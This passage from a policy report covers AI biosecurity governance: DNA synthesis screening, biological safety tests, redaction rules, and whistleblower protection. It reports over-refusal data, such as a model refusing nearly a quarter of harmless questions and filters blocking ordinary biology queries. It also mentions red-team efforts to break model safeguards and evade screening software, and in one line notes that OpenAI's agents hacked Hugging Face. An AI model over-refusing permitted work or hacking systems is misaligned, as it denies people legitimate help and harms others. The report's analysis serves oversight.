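Even a national law would leave gaps. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out what the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio would count as success by 2030. More than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure refers to the suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. The plan therefore includes keeping buyers uncertain about which suppliers have weak screening, which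 would limit what regulators could publish about test results.

### Why both sides support screening

On 3 June 2026, scientists, technologists and former officials published an open letter on DNA synthesis, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The letter asked Congress to require sellers to screen orders and keep records that could help investigators trace an attack. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter. Leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA also signed, including those of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, according to Mint. S. 3741 as introduced would require screening but does not expressly require recordkeeping.

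Synthesis screening has support on both sides of the argument about AI rules. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026), whose staff helped write the data levels, praised S. 3741. Anthropic's plan for regulating large developers includes synthesis screening as a separate measure. People who disagree about which AI developers to regulate can agree on screening because it doesn't require them to settle that question. Screening also works against someone who used an open-weight model, a foreign model or no AI at all.

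Self-interest also helps explain support for the bill. Senator Cotton's office lists Twist, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among its supporters. Companies that already screen orders would have few new costs, while competitors that don't would have to start paying for screening. Hopkins lists regulatory capture among the risks, and a rule that suited established sellers too well could keep out new ones. AI companies give up even less, because the duties fall on another industry. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that they would accept equally strict rules for themselves, although Anthropic has separately proposed some.

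### Why screening cannot replace oversight of models

Screening covers only people who order DNA or use a machine that checks their designs. It does not stop a model from helping someone plan, correct a failed experiment or work with material from another source. Gronvall stresses that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. She calls screening one tool among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks. S. 3741 describes screening as a "stopgap" until the government has a comprehensive strategy.

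More capable models could also cancel out the benefit of screening. Suppose, with invented figures, that sellers stop nine in ten dangerous orders. If AI helps ten times as many people reach the point of ordering, as many will obtain DNA as before screening began. Screening would still help, because without it ten times as many would succeed. But it would no longer keep the risk as low as it was before AI increased the number of orders, and only safeguards on the models could reduce that number.

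DNA sellers also need to know what the models can do. In the 2025 test, researchers found the gap in the sellers' screening software by deliberately using AI design tools to try to evade it, and NTI wants Congress to authorise NIST to repeat such tests regularly. Model developers could also warn screening companies before releasing a tool whose designs are harder to recognise. A large company could do this as part of the safety testing required under a rule for large developers, but for a university group, a biology-specific rule or a funder would have to require it.

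## Safety testing and redacted public reports

A developer can warn DNA sellers about a new model only if it has tested what the model can do. Lawmakers then have to decide how much of the test results the public should see. Publishing too much detail could help someone cause harm, but readers need enough to check the developer's claims for themselves.

### What a biological test can include

The cheapest tests are sets of questions that a computer can score. Some measure knowledge, often by multiple choice. Others give the model practical work, such as finding the fault in a failed procedure or programming a laboratory robot. A developer can run both kinds on every new version. The scores measure how the model performs on its own, not what a beginner could do with it.

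In expert probing, specialists question the model at length, follow up on its mistakes and judge how much its advice would help a real project. They may find problems that nobody thought to include in a question set, but two groups of specialists may reach different verdicts on the same model. Trials with people measure uplift directly but are slow and expensive.

Tests of safeguards check whether the model refuses dangerous requests when its filters are on. *BioTIER*, SecureBio's refusal test, has 542 questions written by 15 specialists. A model should refuse 398 of them and answer the other 144, which are harmless. Without the harmless questions, a model could get full marks by refusing everything. SecureBio ran the test on 52 models in 2026, and they refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the dangerous questions. The most cautious, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also refused almost a quarter of the harmless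 ones, mostly on topics close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous. The test counts any substantive answer as a failure to refuse, whether or not the answer is correct, so it measures access to information and not uplift. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI tests its safeguards by offering a $50,000 bounty to vetted outsiders who try to break its biological protections, so that it can repair the weaknesses they find.

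Testers need to measure ability and safeguards separately, because refusals can hide ability. SecureBio reports that some newer models score lower on its biology index than older models from the same family, because the newer ones refuse the riskier tasks. Testers need a version of the model without filters to measure its ability, and the version the public will use to measure what people can get from a hosted model. For an open-weight model, the ability result matters more, since users can remove the safeguards.

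Safety test results can help a developer decide whether to release a model, who may use it, which filters it needs and how closely to guard its weights. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to publish a plan explaining how they use test results to decide whether to release a model and whether to use it inside the company.

No test gives the probability of an attack. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) is mostly about how far test results are from an estimate of real-world risk. Such an estimate would also need to account for how many people want to cause harm and what they could obtain.

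### What developers found in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a non-novel weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds.

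Reaching a threshold changes the safeguards Anthropic plans to apply but does not by itself stop a release. At the lower threshold, the company filters requests and answers, checks the users it exempts from the filters, and protects the model's weights against theft. At the higher threshold, it would cover more kinds of use with protections at least as strong. It also recommends that the whole industry adopt much tighter security then, though it says it cannot commit to this alone.

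Several developers reported where their models stood:

- Anthropic applied the safeguards for its lower threshold to Claude Opus 4.8, on evidence that the model could plausibly help people with basic training. It judged that the model did not reach the higher threshold.
- OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" in biological and chemical capability.
- Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for weapons of mass destruction. Gemini 3 Pro did reach an earlier alert threshold, and the company took precautions with both models.

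These results come from *BioTIER*'s summary of the developers' own reports. In June and September 2026, Anthropic also concluded that newer models had reached the threshold for non-novel weapons but not the one for novel weapons. The June finding was a close judgement. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (the safety report published with the models) that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the model only helps a team of experts or can replace its scarcest member, and no question set can measure that difference directly.

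Anthropic acted on the lower threshold of evidence that its models could plausibly help. That is a sensible basis for precautions, but it is weaker than proof that they do help. The only large laboratory trial, which tested mid-2025 models, could not settle the question.

The companies' findings are hard to compare because each company sets its own capability thresholds. Readers cannot tell from the published classifications whether Gemini 3.1 Pro is less capable in biology than GPT-5.5 or Google's critical level is harder to reach than OpenAI's "High".

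### What Anthropic withholds and who checks it

Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months in addition to its system cards. It promises to keep redactions to a minimum, but its policy allows it to remove, among other things, trade secrets, private information, anything it may not legally disclose and anything that someone could exploit to cause harm. The company says it will acknowledge each redaction and try to give a brief reason, though it expects many of the reasons to be very general.

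At least 200 employees receive the full report. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, so the company itself ultimately judges whether a model has reached a biological threshold.

The policy requires a full outside review only when a report both covers a model that has reached a separate threshold for automating AI research and is redacted so heavily that outsiders could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. A heavily redacted report on a model that had reached the novel-weapons threshold would therefore not need outside review if the model fell short of the AI research threshold. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can still ask for a review, and the company says it is working towards making such reviews routine. But biology is where redactions are most likely to remove important evidence, so a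 biological threshold should trigger a review too.

Outsiders can check some of a company's safety claims without its permission. In SecureBio's refusal test, for example, Opus 4.8 refused about 95% of the dangerous questions, which broadly supports Anthropic's account of its safeguards. The test cannot confirm Anthropic's finding about novel weapons, because checking that would require access to the model without its filters.

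### Safeguards that change after release

A system card describes a model at the time of release, but the developer can change a hosted model's safeguards at any time. When SecureBio repeated its test on four models on 2 July 2026, only weeks after the first run, three of them had changed a great deal:

| Model | Dangerous questions refused in May | Dangerous questions refused in July |
|---|---|---|
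| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

All four answered nearly the same share of harmless questions as before. Gemini therefore improved with very little loss of usefulness to ordinary users. The other two models became more permissive about dangerous questions without becoming noticeably more useful for safe ones.

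Developers sometimes loosen safeguards for good reasons. According to Hindustan Times, Claude Fable 5 launched with filters that blocked many ordinary biology questions, and an update in August cut these mistaken blocks by about 85%. Anyone assessing the risk would also want to know whether the update increased the number of dangerous requests that got through.

Neither of the main proposals clearly requires a new report when a developer loosens the filters on an existing model. The FRONTIER Act would require one after a "substantial modification", such as publishing the weights or adding a feature, but would leave officials to define the term more precisely. Anthropic's June proposal would require a new system card when a developer releases a model with weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability. If the developer only loosened an existing model's filters, readers might have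 to wait up to six months for the next risk report. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring a short notice whenever a model's score on a standard refusal test drops by more than a set amount.

### Redaction rules in three texts

California's SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's June proposal all let developers redact their public reports. The FRONTIER Act has one rule for reports that developers write themselves and another for outside assessments of very large developers.

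| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, developer's own reports | FRONTIER Act, outside assessments | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted grounds | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same, plus the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security, personal privacy | Trade secrets, other laws, and material harm to public safety, model security or national security |
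| Limit on cuts | Only what is necessary | None stated beyond the grounds | Only what is reasonably necessary | Only what is necessary |
| Explanation to readers | Character of the cut and reason for it, as far as the grounds for secrecy allow | Character and reason | Character and reason | Nature of the cut |
| Who sees the full text | The developer keeps it for five years | The federal Under Secretary for AI Security receives a copy | The assessor and the Under Secretary; the Attorney General on request | An independent evaluator |
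| Who can question a cut | No special procedure | No special procedure | The Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general | The evaluator, in a published review |

SB 53 relies most on the developer's good faith, because no outsider routinely sees what the developer removed. The FRONTIER Act is stronger on this point. Officials who think a developer has cut too much from an outside assessment can ask the Under Secretary to review the redaction. The Under Secretary must decide within 30 days and may read the full report, but need not. But the bill sets up no such procedure for the reports that developers publish with each model, where the results of their own biological tests would first appear. The Under Secretary would receive the full text of those reports and would have to notice any problem unprompted.

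The bill is also unclear about whether the government would receive the full reports from large developers' yearly audits. One clause gives the government a redacted copy of the audit report, while another requires an unredacted copy of any publication that a developer has redacted. Congress could clarify this with a one-sentence amendment.

The term "risk-prevention mechanisms" could cause more trouble because it could be read to cover how often a developer's filters fail, as well as how they work. Developers have good reason to hide exactly how their filters recognise a dangerous request, but readers need to know the failure rate if the argument for releasing a model rests on those filters. A better rule would protect the design of a safeguard and require developers to publish its measured performance.

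Anthropic's proposal would require the least explanation of each redaction but give the evaluator a larger role. The evaluator would read the full report and publish an opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they concealed anything important. Requiring less explanation suits biology well because a specific reason for a redaction may reveal the information being withheld. The proposal does not expressly give the government the full report. A law could combine the two approaches by sending the full report to an agency, as the FRONTIER Act does, and requiring the evaluator to publish an opinion.

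### Can the public reach the same conclusion?

Under Anthropic's proposal, a redacted risk report should let readers follow most of the reasoning and "reach a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk" as someone with all the developer's information.

This is a better goal than a limit on the number of redactions, because one missing figure can matter more than twenty missing pages. It is also realistic for much of biology. A reader can judge the 2025 laboratory trial from its number of participants, success rates and margins of error, without knowing the details of any procedure. In *BioTIER*, SecureBio reported that the four models with the best refusal scores shared a weakness in one subject, which accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous questions they failed to refuse. It disguised the subject, so readers can see that the safeguards have a serious gap without would-be attackers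 learning where it is.

The standard has two weaknesses. A trusting reader could agree with a report that contains no evidence, so agreement alone proves little. Anthropic partly addresses this by asking that readers be able to follow most of the reasoning. The standard also compares readers with the developer, which may know very little. If a company runs one weak test and publishes the full results, the public can reach the same poorly informed conclusion as the company. Lawmakers therefore need a separate rule on how much testing developers must do.

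Someone also has to check whether a report meets the standard. An evaluator could rate the risk after reading only the public version, then read the full version and rate it again. A large difference would show that the redactions had changed how serious the risk appears. Giving the two versions to different experts would be better still, since one person may find it hard to admit a change of mind. Under Anthropic's similar proposal, evaluators would say whether the redactions matter, but they would not have to record a judgement before seeing the full text.

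### One finding in three versions

An invented example shows how much information a well-redacted report can keep. A company's threshold is a doubling of beginners' success, and the finding comes from a written planning task with no laboratory work. The phrases in italics replace details that the full report would give.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Full | Of 20 science graduates who used the model without filters, 14 wrote a plan that experts judged workable. Of 20 who had only the internet, 5 did. The model helped most at *a named stage*, where it corrected *a specific mistake*. With the filters on, our testers obtained this help in 3 of 200 attempts by using *a described technique*, which we have since blocked. The model reaches our threshold, and we will release it only with filters. |
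| Redacted | Of 20 science graduates who used the model without filters, 14 wrote a plan that experts judged workable. Of 20 who had only the internet, 5 did. The model helped most at a stage where beginners usually fail (name of the stage and nature of the help removed for public safety). With the filters on, our testers obtained this help in 3 of 200 attempts (technique removed for public safety), and we have since blocked the technique. The model reaches our threshold, and we will release it only with filters. |
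| Over-redacted | We tested the model with volunteers (details removed as trade secrets). The results were in line with our expectations (figures removed for public safety). We consider the remaining risk acceptable. |

A reader of the redacted version can work out that success rose from 25% to 70%, a 2.8-fold increase that is above the threshold. The reader can also see that the groups were small and that the model helps at a difficult stage, which matters more than help at an easy one. Before the repair, the filter had a failure rate of 1.5%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have had about a 78% chance of getting through at least once.

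The public still cannot check whether the repair works, because that requires knowing the technique. An evaluator with the full text could retry the technique and report only whether it failed. The over-redacted version leaves readers with nothing to check. It even omits that the model reached the threshold, a fact that would tell an attacker very little.

### What large firms can pay for, and who sets the scope

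Safety testing suits rules for large developers in most respects. These firms can afford trials and specialists, and they can give evaluators secure access to a model without its filters. Because they host their leading models, they can also act on bad results after release.

A company that designs its own safety test can choose an easy one. The FRONTIER Act would let large developers set their own risk thresholds, subject to minimum requirements that officials would write. Each large developer would also hire an outside auditor every year to report whether the company had followed its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass. The company could not make the auditor's payment depend on the result, but it could insist that the auditor work on its premises and could restrict note-taking.

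Very large developers would face a stricter check. A licensed organisation would assess whether their safety measures were adequate and report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The report would have to describe any material limits on the assessor's access. The company would have 14 days to say how it would fix any problems, and the assessor would then have a week to say whether the plan was good enough. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. "Adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, so assessors could disagree about adequacy even if they agreed on every biological result.

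A company that chooses its own assessor may look for a lenient one. Anthropic suggested in June that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, at least in the most serious cases. Developers could also pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depended on a single client. Either measure would protect evaluators' independence better than a ban on owning shares in the developer, because an evaluator with no shares may still want to be hired again.

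Shared standards would make it easier to choose a test and to compare companies' results. SecureBio argues that two models' scores are comparable only if testers use the same test with the same settings. It thinks standards are especially urgent in biology because dangerous ability will probably appear gradually, with no single clear threshold. It cites the release of Claude Fable 5 as a warning, because officials worried about the model's safeguards but had no established procedure for assessing them. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model, and the company withdrew it worldwide. The department has since lifted its restrictions.

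A fixed standard can become outdated, and developers can train a model to pass it. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by requiring assessors to explain how they will keep their methods current, and by taking away their licences if the technology makes those methods obsolete. A sound arrangement would combine a small common set of tests, for comparison, with new tests that developers do not see in advance.

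### Small biological laboratories

Small developers of biological models often lack a biosecurity specialist and the budget for an outside evaluator, and may have no way to keep dangerous results secure. Tests written for chatbots do not suit protein-design models, so testers have to examine the designs the models produce.

A realistic test could produce hazardous information, such as a dangerous design that works. Confirming the result in a laboratory would add a risk of accidents. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* warns that AI may lead more under-resourced laboratories to work with dangerous materials without the capacity to do so safely. A law requiring every small developer to prove in a laboratory what its model could do might add to that problem. Using harmless stand-ins avoids much of the danger, and tests that need more than a stand-in would be safer in a specialised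 facility.

Public reports are also riskier for open-weight biological models. A company that announces its hosted model has reached a biological threshold can still control who uses it, but a university that announces its downloadable model has a dangerous ability tells attackers which file to look for. Webster and colleagues probably left names out of their risk index for this reason. Anthropic's standard for public reports is therefore a poor fit for these models. A small laboratory could instead send its full results to an agency before release, and the agency could publish totals that don't identify individual models. The public would then learn how common dangerous tools are but would have to trust the agency about each one.

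Testing in two stages would keep costs down. Every developer of a biological model would complete a short first check, such as Hanke and colleagues' "quick scan". Only models that raised concern would need full tests, which a government laboratory could run without charge.

The main risk is that dangerous models pass the first stage and never undergo the full tests. Officials could check for this by fully testing a random sample of the models that passed. If they tested 50 and found none dangerous, the true share among the models that passed could still be as high as about 6%, so a small sample would reveal the problem only if it were common. Officials would also need to check some developers' answers against their training records, because the first stage depends on honest answers.

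SecureBio also suggests requiring independent biological tests of any model that the government buys or uses. This rule would not need a size threshold to cover small companies that sell to the government, but it would miss a university model that anyone can download for free.

### A government tester and the new UK laboratory

A government tester could serve both options. It could check large companies without being paid by them, and give small laboratories expertise and secure facilities. It could also use secret information about threats that no private evaluator would see. Anthropic says a government agency would ideally be able to do the independent evaluator's whole job. The obstacles are practical. The agency would need scarce specialists, the legal power to examine a model whose developer did not volunteer it, and some protection from ministers who wanted a good result for a favoured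 company.

The United Kingdom announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) says the lab will first work to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. Hindustan Times says the lab aims to prevent AI-assisted weapons, but the Cabinet Office's announcement does not mention testing companies' models. The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation with a scientific advisory committee.

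The UK already has a separate body, the AI Security Institute, that evaluates the risks and capabilities of advanced models. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that the institute will receive another £120 million for testing and research as part of the same package. That money is probably more important than the new lab for checking what AI models can do.

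The lab could still improve biological testing. It plans to bring AI specialists and biologists together, and Basecamp Research, a British company, will give it access to specialised biological models. If the government asked the lab to help the institute design tests for such models, it could fill a gap left by tests written for chatbots. But the lab would rely on OpenAI and Anthropic in its daily research, so the institute should keep control of the tests and of what it publishes about the results. OpenAI is contributing £100 million in computing and model credits and access to its models, and Anthropic is contributing up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support.

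## Whistleblower protection

When a company redacts a safety report, its own staff may be the only people who can compare the public version with the full one. If Anthropic's public risk report did not disclose that a model had reached a biological threshold, any of the 200 or more employees who receive the full text could notice. An auditor might also notice, but auditors usually see the company only at intervals.

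Whether an employee speaks up depends partly on the law. To protect whistleblowers, a law has to cover both the subject of the report and the person who makes it, specify whom they can safely tell, forbid retaliation, and provide a remedy if the employer retaliates anyway. If one of these is missing, the others may do little good. For example, a law that protects only employees does not help a contractor, however many dangers it lists as reportable.

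The biggest problem with whistleblower protection for AI and biology is what kinds of reports the law covers. Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but a developer can release a dangerous model without breaking any law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes state laws as patchy and usually limited to reports of legal violations, with New York as an exception.

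### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 extends the state's general whistleblower law. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee may report a breach of SB 53 to the authorities. Breaches include failing to report a serious incident and, for large developers, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The rule on false or misleading statements matters most for redacted reports, because a report that called the remaining risk acceptable while hiding a failed test could well be misleading, even though a redaction is not false in itself. An employee who reports it needs only reasonable cause to believe that it is misleading.

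"Covered employees" may also report a danger that breaks no law. These are the people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute thinks courts may have to decide whether this definition covers only a few safety specialists or also, for example, everyone who works on information security.

Under California's law, the danger must be specific and substantial, and it must come from a catastrophic risk, which has the same threshold as in the FRONTIER Act (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage). New York's law covers significant harm to even one person. A pandemic would easily pass California's threshold, but a tester who knows only that a model did well on a worrying task may struggle to judge whether the result points to harm on that scale. The Institute expects this uncertainty to discourage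 reports.

Covered employees can report concerns to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and brief the board every quarter. But the law does not expressly stop a company from trying to identify who made a report. In biology, where perhaps five people know a particular test result, the company could often guess who it was.

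An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and ask a court to stop it, and the law shifts part of the burden of proof to the employer. The state can fine a company only up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $10,000 is 0.002% of that revenue, so deterrence depends mostly on the threat of a lawsuit.

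### The federal proposals

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and Obernolte sponsored the House version. The bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used this test for decades and that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. This standard would therefore suit a biology tester much better than California's threshold. The bill also covers security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal AI technology, and it would stop employers from using contracts signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration. A summary on Longterm Wiki lists its remedies as reinstatement, back pay and compensatory damages.

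Commentators disagree about whether Grassley's bill would cover contractors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) lists them among the people it would protect, while Sayidali and colleagues attribute that extension to a nearly identical amendment that Grassley and a Democratic colleague offered to the annual defence bill in June 2026. Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending in early November. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were still negotiating the contents of the defence bill at the end of November.

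DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the whistleblower section of that June 2026 discussion draft covered employees and independent contractors who reported "AI violations", meaning breaches of federal law or regulations related to AI. On that description, it protected contractors better than SB 53 does, but offered less to anyone worried about a danger that broke no law. The draft's disclosure and audit duties would also have expired after three years, leaving fewer federal rules whose breach a worker could report.

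The FRONTIER Act, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, does not ban retaliation against whistleblowers. It would create a confidential channel through which any member of the public, including an employee, could report a critical safety incident. The listed incidents include stolen model weights, loss of control and harm that has already happened, but not a concealed test result, so the channel would exclude much of what a biology tester might want to report. Only large developers could use a second channel, for reports of catastrophic risk. Officials would have to review every report from a developer but could choose whether to read one from the public.

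SB 53's ban on retaliation would probably survive the bill's pre-emption clause, which does not mention retaliation. California's general whistleblower law should survive too, because it does not target AI developers. But if the clause displaced SB 53's reporting duties, employees would have fewer violations of state law to report. A company might also argue that the monthly updates are disclosures that only Congress may regulate. A sentence in the bill preserving state whistleblower laws would settle whether these protections survive.

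The June draft went further, combining its own whistleblower protection with pre-emption that DLA Piper thought could reach the state frontier laws. Six months earlier, in a coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), whistleblower groups had supported Grassley's bill but called federal protection "in no way a fair exchange" for broad pre-emption. Their caution seems right for biology, since the draft might have replaced California's protection for reporting dangers that break no law with protection only for reporting breaches.

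### Protection in the European Union

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The Directive protects employees, self-employed contractors, trainees, volunteers and people who work for suppliers. It also covers relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. The Institute for Law & AI considers this important in the San Francisco area, where spouses often both work in AI. People may report inside the organisation or to an authority. They may go public if the authority fails to act in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

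The EU protection covers more people than SB 53 and lets them report to more recipients, but the report must still concern a breach of EU law. If ESM3 falls outside the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, the Act's duties for those models don't apply to its developer. An employee who thinks ESM3 is dangerous would then need to identify another EU rule the company had broken to be protected.

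### Three people with the same worry

Suppose three people each believe a biological danger is going unreported. The first is a safety tester employed by a large developer in California. The second is a freelance contractor who tests that company's models for weaknesses. The third is a postdoctoral researcher at an American university, paid from a federal grant, whose group is about to publish a biological model. The table shows which of them each law or proposal would protect.

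| Law or proposal | Employed safety tester | Freelance contractor | Postdoctoral researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, for breaches and probably for catastrophic dangers | No, unless a court treats the contractor as an employee | No |
| Federal law on contractors and grantees (41 U.S.C. 4712) | Possibly, if the company has a federal contract or grant | Doubtful | Yes, for a substantial and specific danger |
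| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes | Probably | Unclear for a university |
| Great American AI Act draft | For breaches of federal AI law | For breaches of federal AI law | Little to report, since few federal AI rules apply |
| FRONTIER Act | No | No | No |
| EU rules, for an equivalent job in the EU | For breaches of the AI Act | For breaches of the AI Act | Only if the Act covers the model |

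SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out contractors and the staff of outside evaluation firms, even though companies often hire outsiders to look for dangerous abilities in their models. Contractors may therefore know as much about a biological result as any employee. Congress or California could cover these workers by adding a few words to a definition.

The postdoctoral researcher has protection outside the AI bills. Section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code protects employees of organisations that receive federal contracts or grants when they report, among other things, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It has no size threshold and does not mention AI. The researcher could report the danger to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the federal official who oversees the grant, or a university employee responsible for investigating misconduct. If the university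 retaliated, the researcher could complain to the funding agency's inspector general. The agency can order reinstatement, back pay and damages, and if it refuses or takes too long, the researcher can sue.

The law still has considerable gaps. Like the November 2026 policy on DNA orders, it applies only where there is federal funding, so it does not cover a laboratory funded entirely by private money. Some postdoctoral researchers hold fellowships and may not count as employees. State universities may be able to claim immunity from a lawsuit. A court may also find a worry about what others could do with a published model too speculative to be "specific". An inspector general normally has 180 days to investigate, which is a long time for someone on a one-year contract. That person's next job may also depend on a reference from the person they reported, and no agency can order a favorable one.

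### What past reports achieved

The best-known AI case is that of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. According to Sayidali and colleagues, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law gave him little help. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not cover risky conduct that was still legal. Their campaign exposed a way of silencing staff, which the current bills respond to, but did not reveal a particular dangerous model.

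Other cases are harder to interpret. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone within a decade. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes growing pressure on Congress afterwards, but nobody can separate the effect of the resignation from that of other events. The leaders of several AI companies called for a slowdown in the same month, and OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face that summer.

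Older whistleblowing cases from biological laboratories mostly involve accidents. In 2010 a federal jury in Connecticut awarded about $1.4 million to Becky McClain, a molecular biologist who said that Pfizer had dismissed her for raising concerns about laboratory safety. She had lost her job years earlier. At Texas A&M University, a watchdog group, the Sunshine Project, used public-records requests to uncover a laboratory infection that the university had failed to report. The disclosure led federal officials to suspend the university's work on dangerous pathogens in 2007, and the university later paid $1 million. The group relied on records laws that would not give it access to a private AI company's files.

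These cases are thin evidence. None involved an insider reporting what an AI model could do in biology, and none shows how many more people would speak up if the law protected them. Evidence is scarce partly because successful internal complaints seldom become public and people who stay silent leave no record. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* cites an anonymous 2024 survey in which many employees of leading AI companies worried about their employers' approach, but this doesn't show that they had anything to report. The case for protection rests mainly on insiders' access to information and the low cost of protecting them.

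### Reporting a danger without spreading it

A report about a biological danger may contain dangerous information. A tester who wants to prove that a model helps at a difficult stage would probably attach the model's answers, and a journalist or an ordinary government office might not keep them safe. The Institute for Law & AI finds that SB 53's channels to outside authorities have no confidentiality requirements, and that the Attorney General and the state's emergency office need access to specialists who can judge such reports. The FRONTIER Act's channel is better designed, because only officials with a specific need to know could see a report.

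The usual proposal is for whistleblowers to report to a few designated officials who have security clearance, know biology and can receive files securely. The whistleblowers would not need clearance themselves. A 1998 law set up a comparable system for American intelligence agencies, whose staff can take urgent concerns involving classified information to an inspector general and then to the intelligence committees of Congress.

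A law could protect the disclosure of an allegation more broadly than the disclosure of the technical detail behind it. It could protect an employee who tells any official that "the public report omits a result above the company's own threshold", since that statement gives an attacker almost no information. It would protect sharing the model's answers only with a cleared recipient. Employees would also be less afraid to make a first report, since they would not have to decide alone which details are hazardous.

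A small group of recipients could bury a complaint, especially one that embarrassed a company the government favoured. Naming at least two recipients, one of them answerable to Congress, would make that harder. So would a deadline after which the employee could say publicly that they had reported a biological risk and received no reply, without giving the details. SB 53 does not expressly protect any public disclosure, even in an emergency. That is sensible for hazardous details but too restrictive for the bare fact that a problem exists.

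### Whether protection needs a size threshold

Lawmakers exempt small developers from testing and audits mainly because of the fixed costs. That reasoning does not justify letting a small laboratory dismiss someone for reporting a danger, because a ban on retaliation costs an employer almost nothing unless it punishes someone or has to defend itself against a mistaken claim. In a separate post, the Institute for Law & AI judges it highly unlikely that such a ban could significantly hold back innovation, and notes that even Dean Ball reacted favourably to SB 53's protections. Those protections apply to frontier developers, so his approval does not necessarily extend to a rule for everyone.

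An anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates and quarterly board briefings takes staff time, and it would not hide anyone's identity in a group of six people. The EU's Whistleblower Directive generally requires internal channels only from organisations with at least 50 workers, but it protects workers in smaller ones too. An American law could similarly ban retaliation by all developers, require internal channels only from large ones, and provide a secure government channel open to everyone.

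Such a law would also have to protect reports of danger as well as reports of breaches. If it protected only people who report breaches of an AI law that exempts small developers, the postdoctoral researcher would have no breach to report, even though the whistleblower law covered them.

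## Liability for biological harm

After a biological attack, the victims will look for someone to sue. The attacker may be dead or have no money, which could leave the developer of an AI model used in the attack as the main defendant. The threat of such a lawsuit might persuade developers to take more care.

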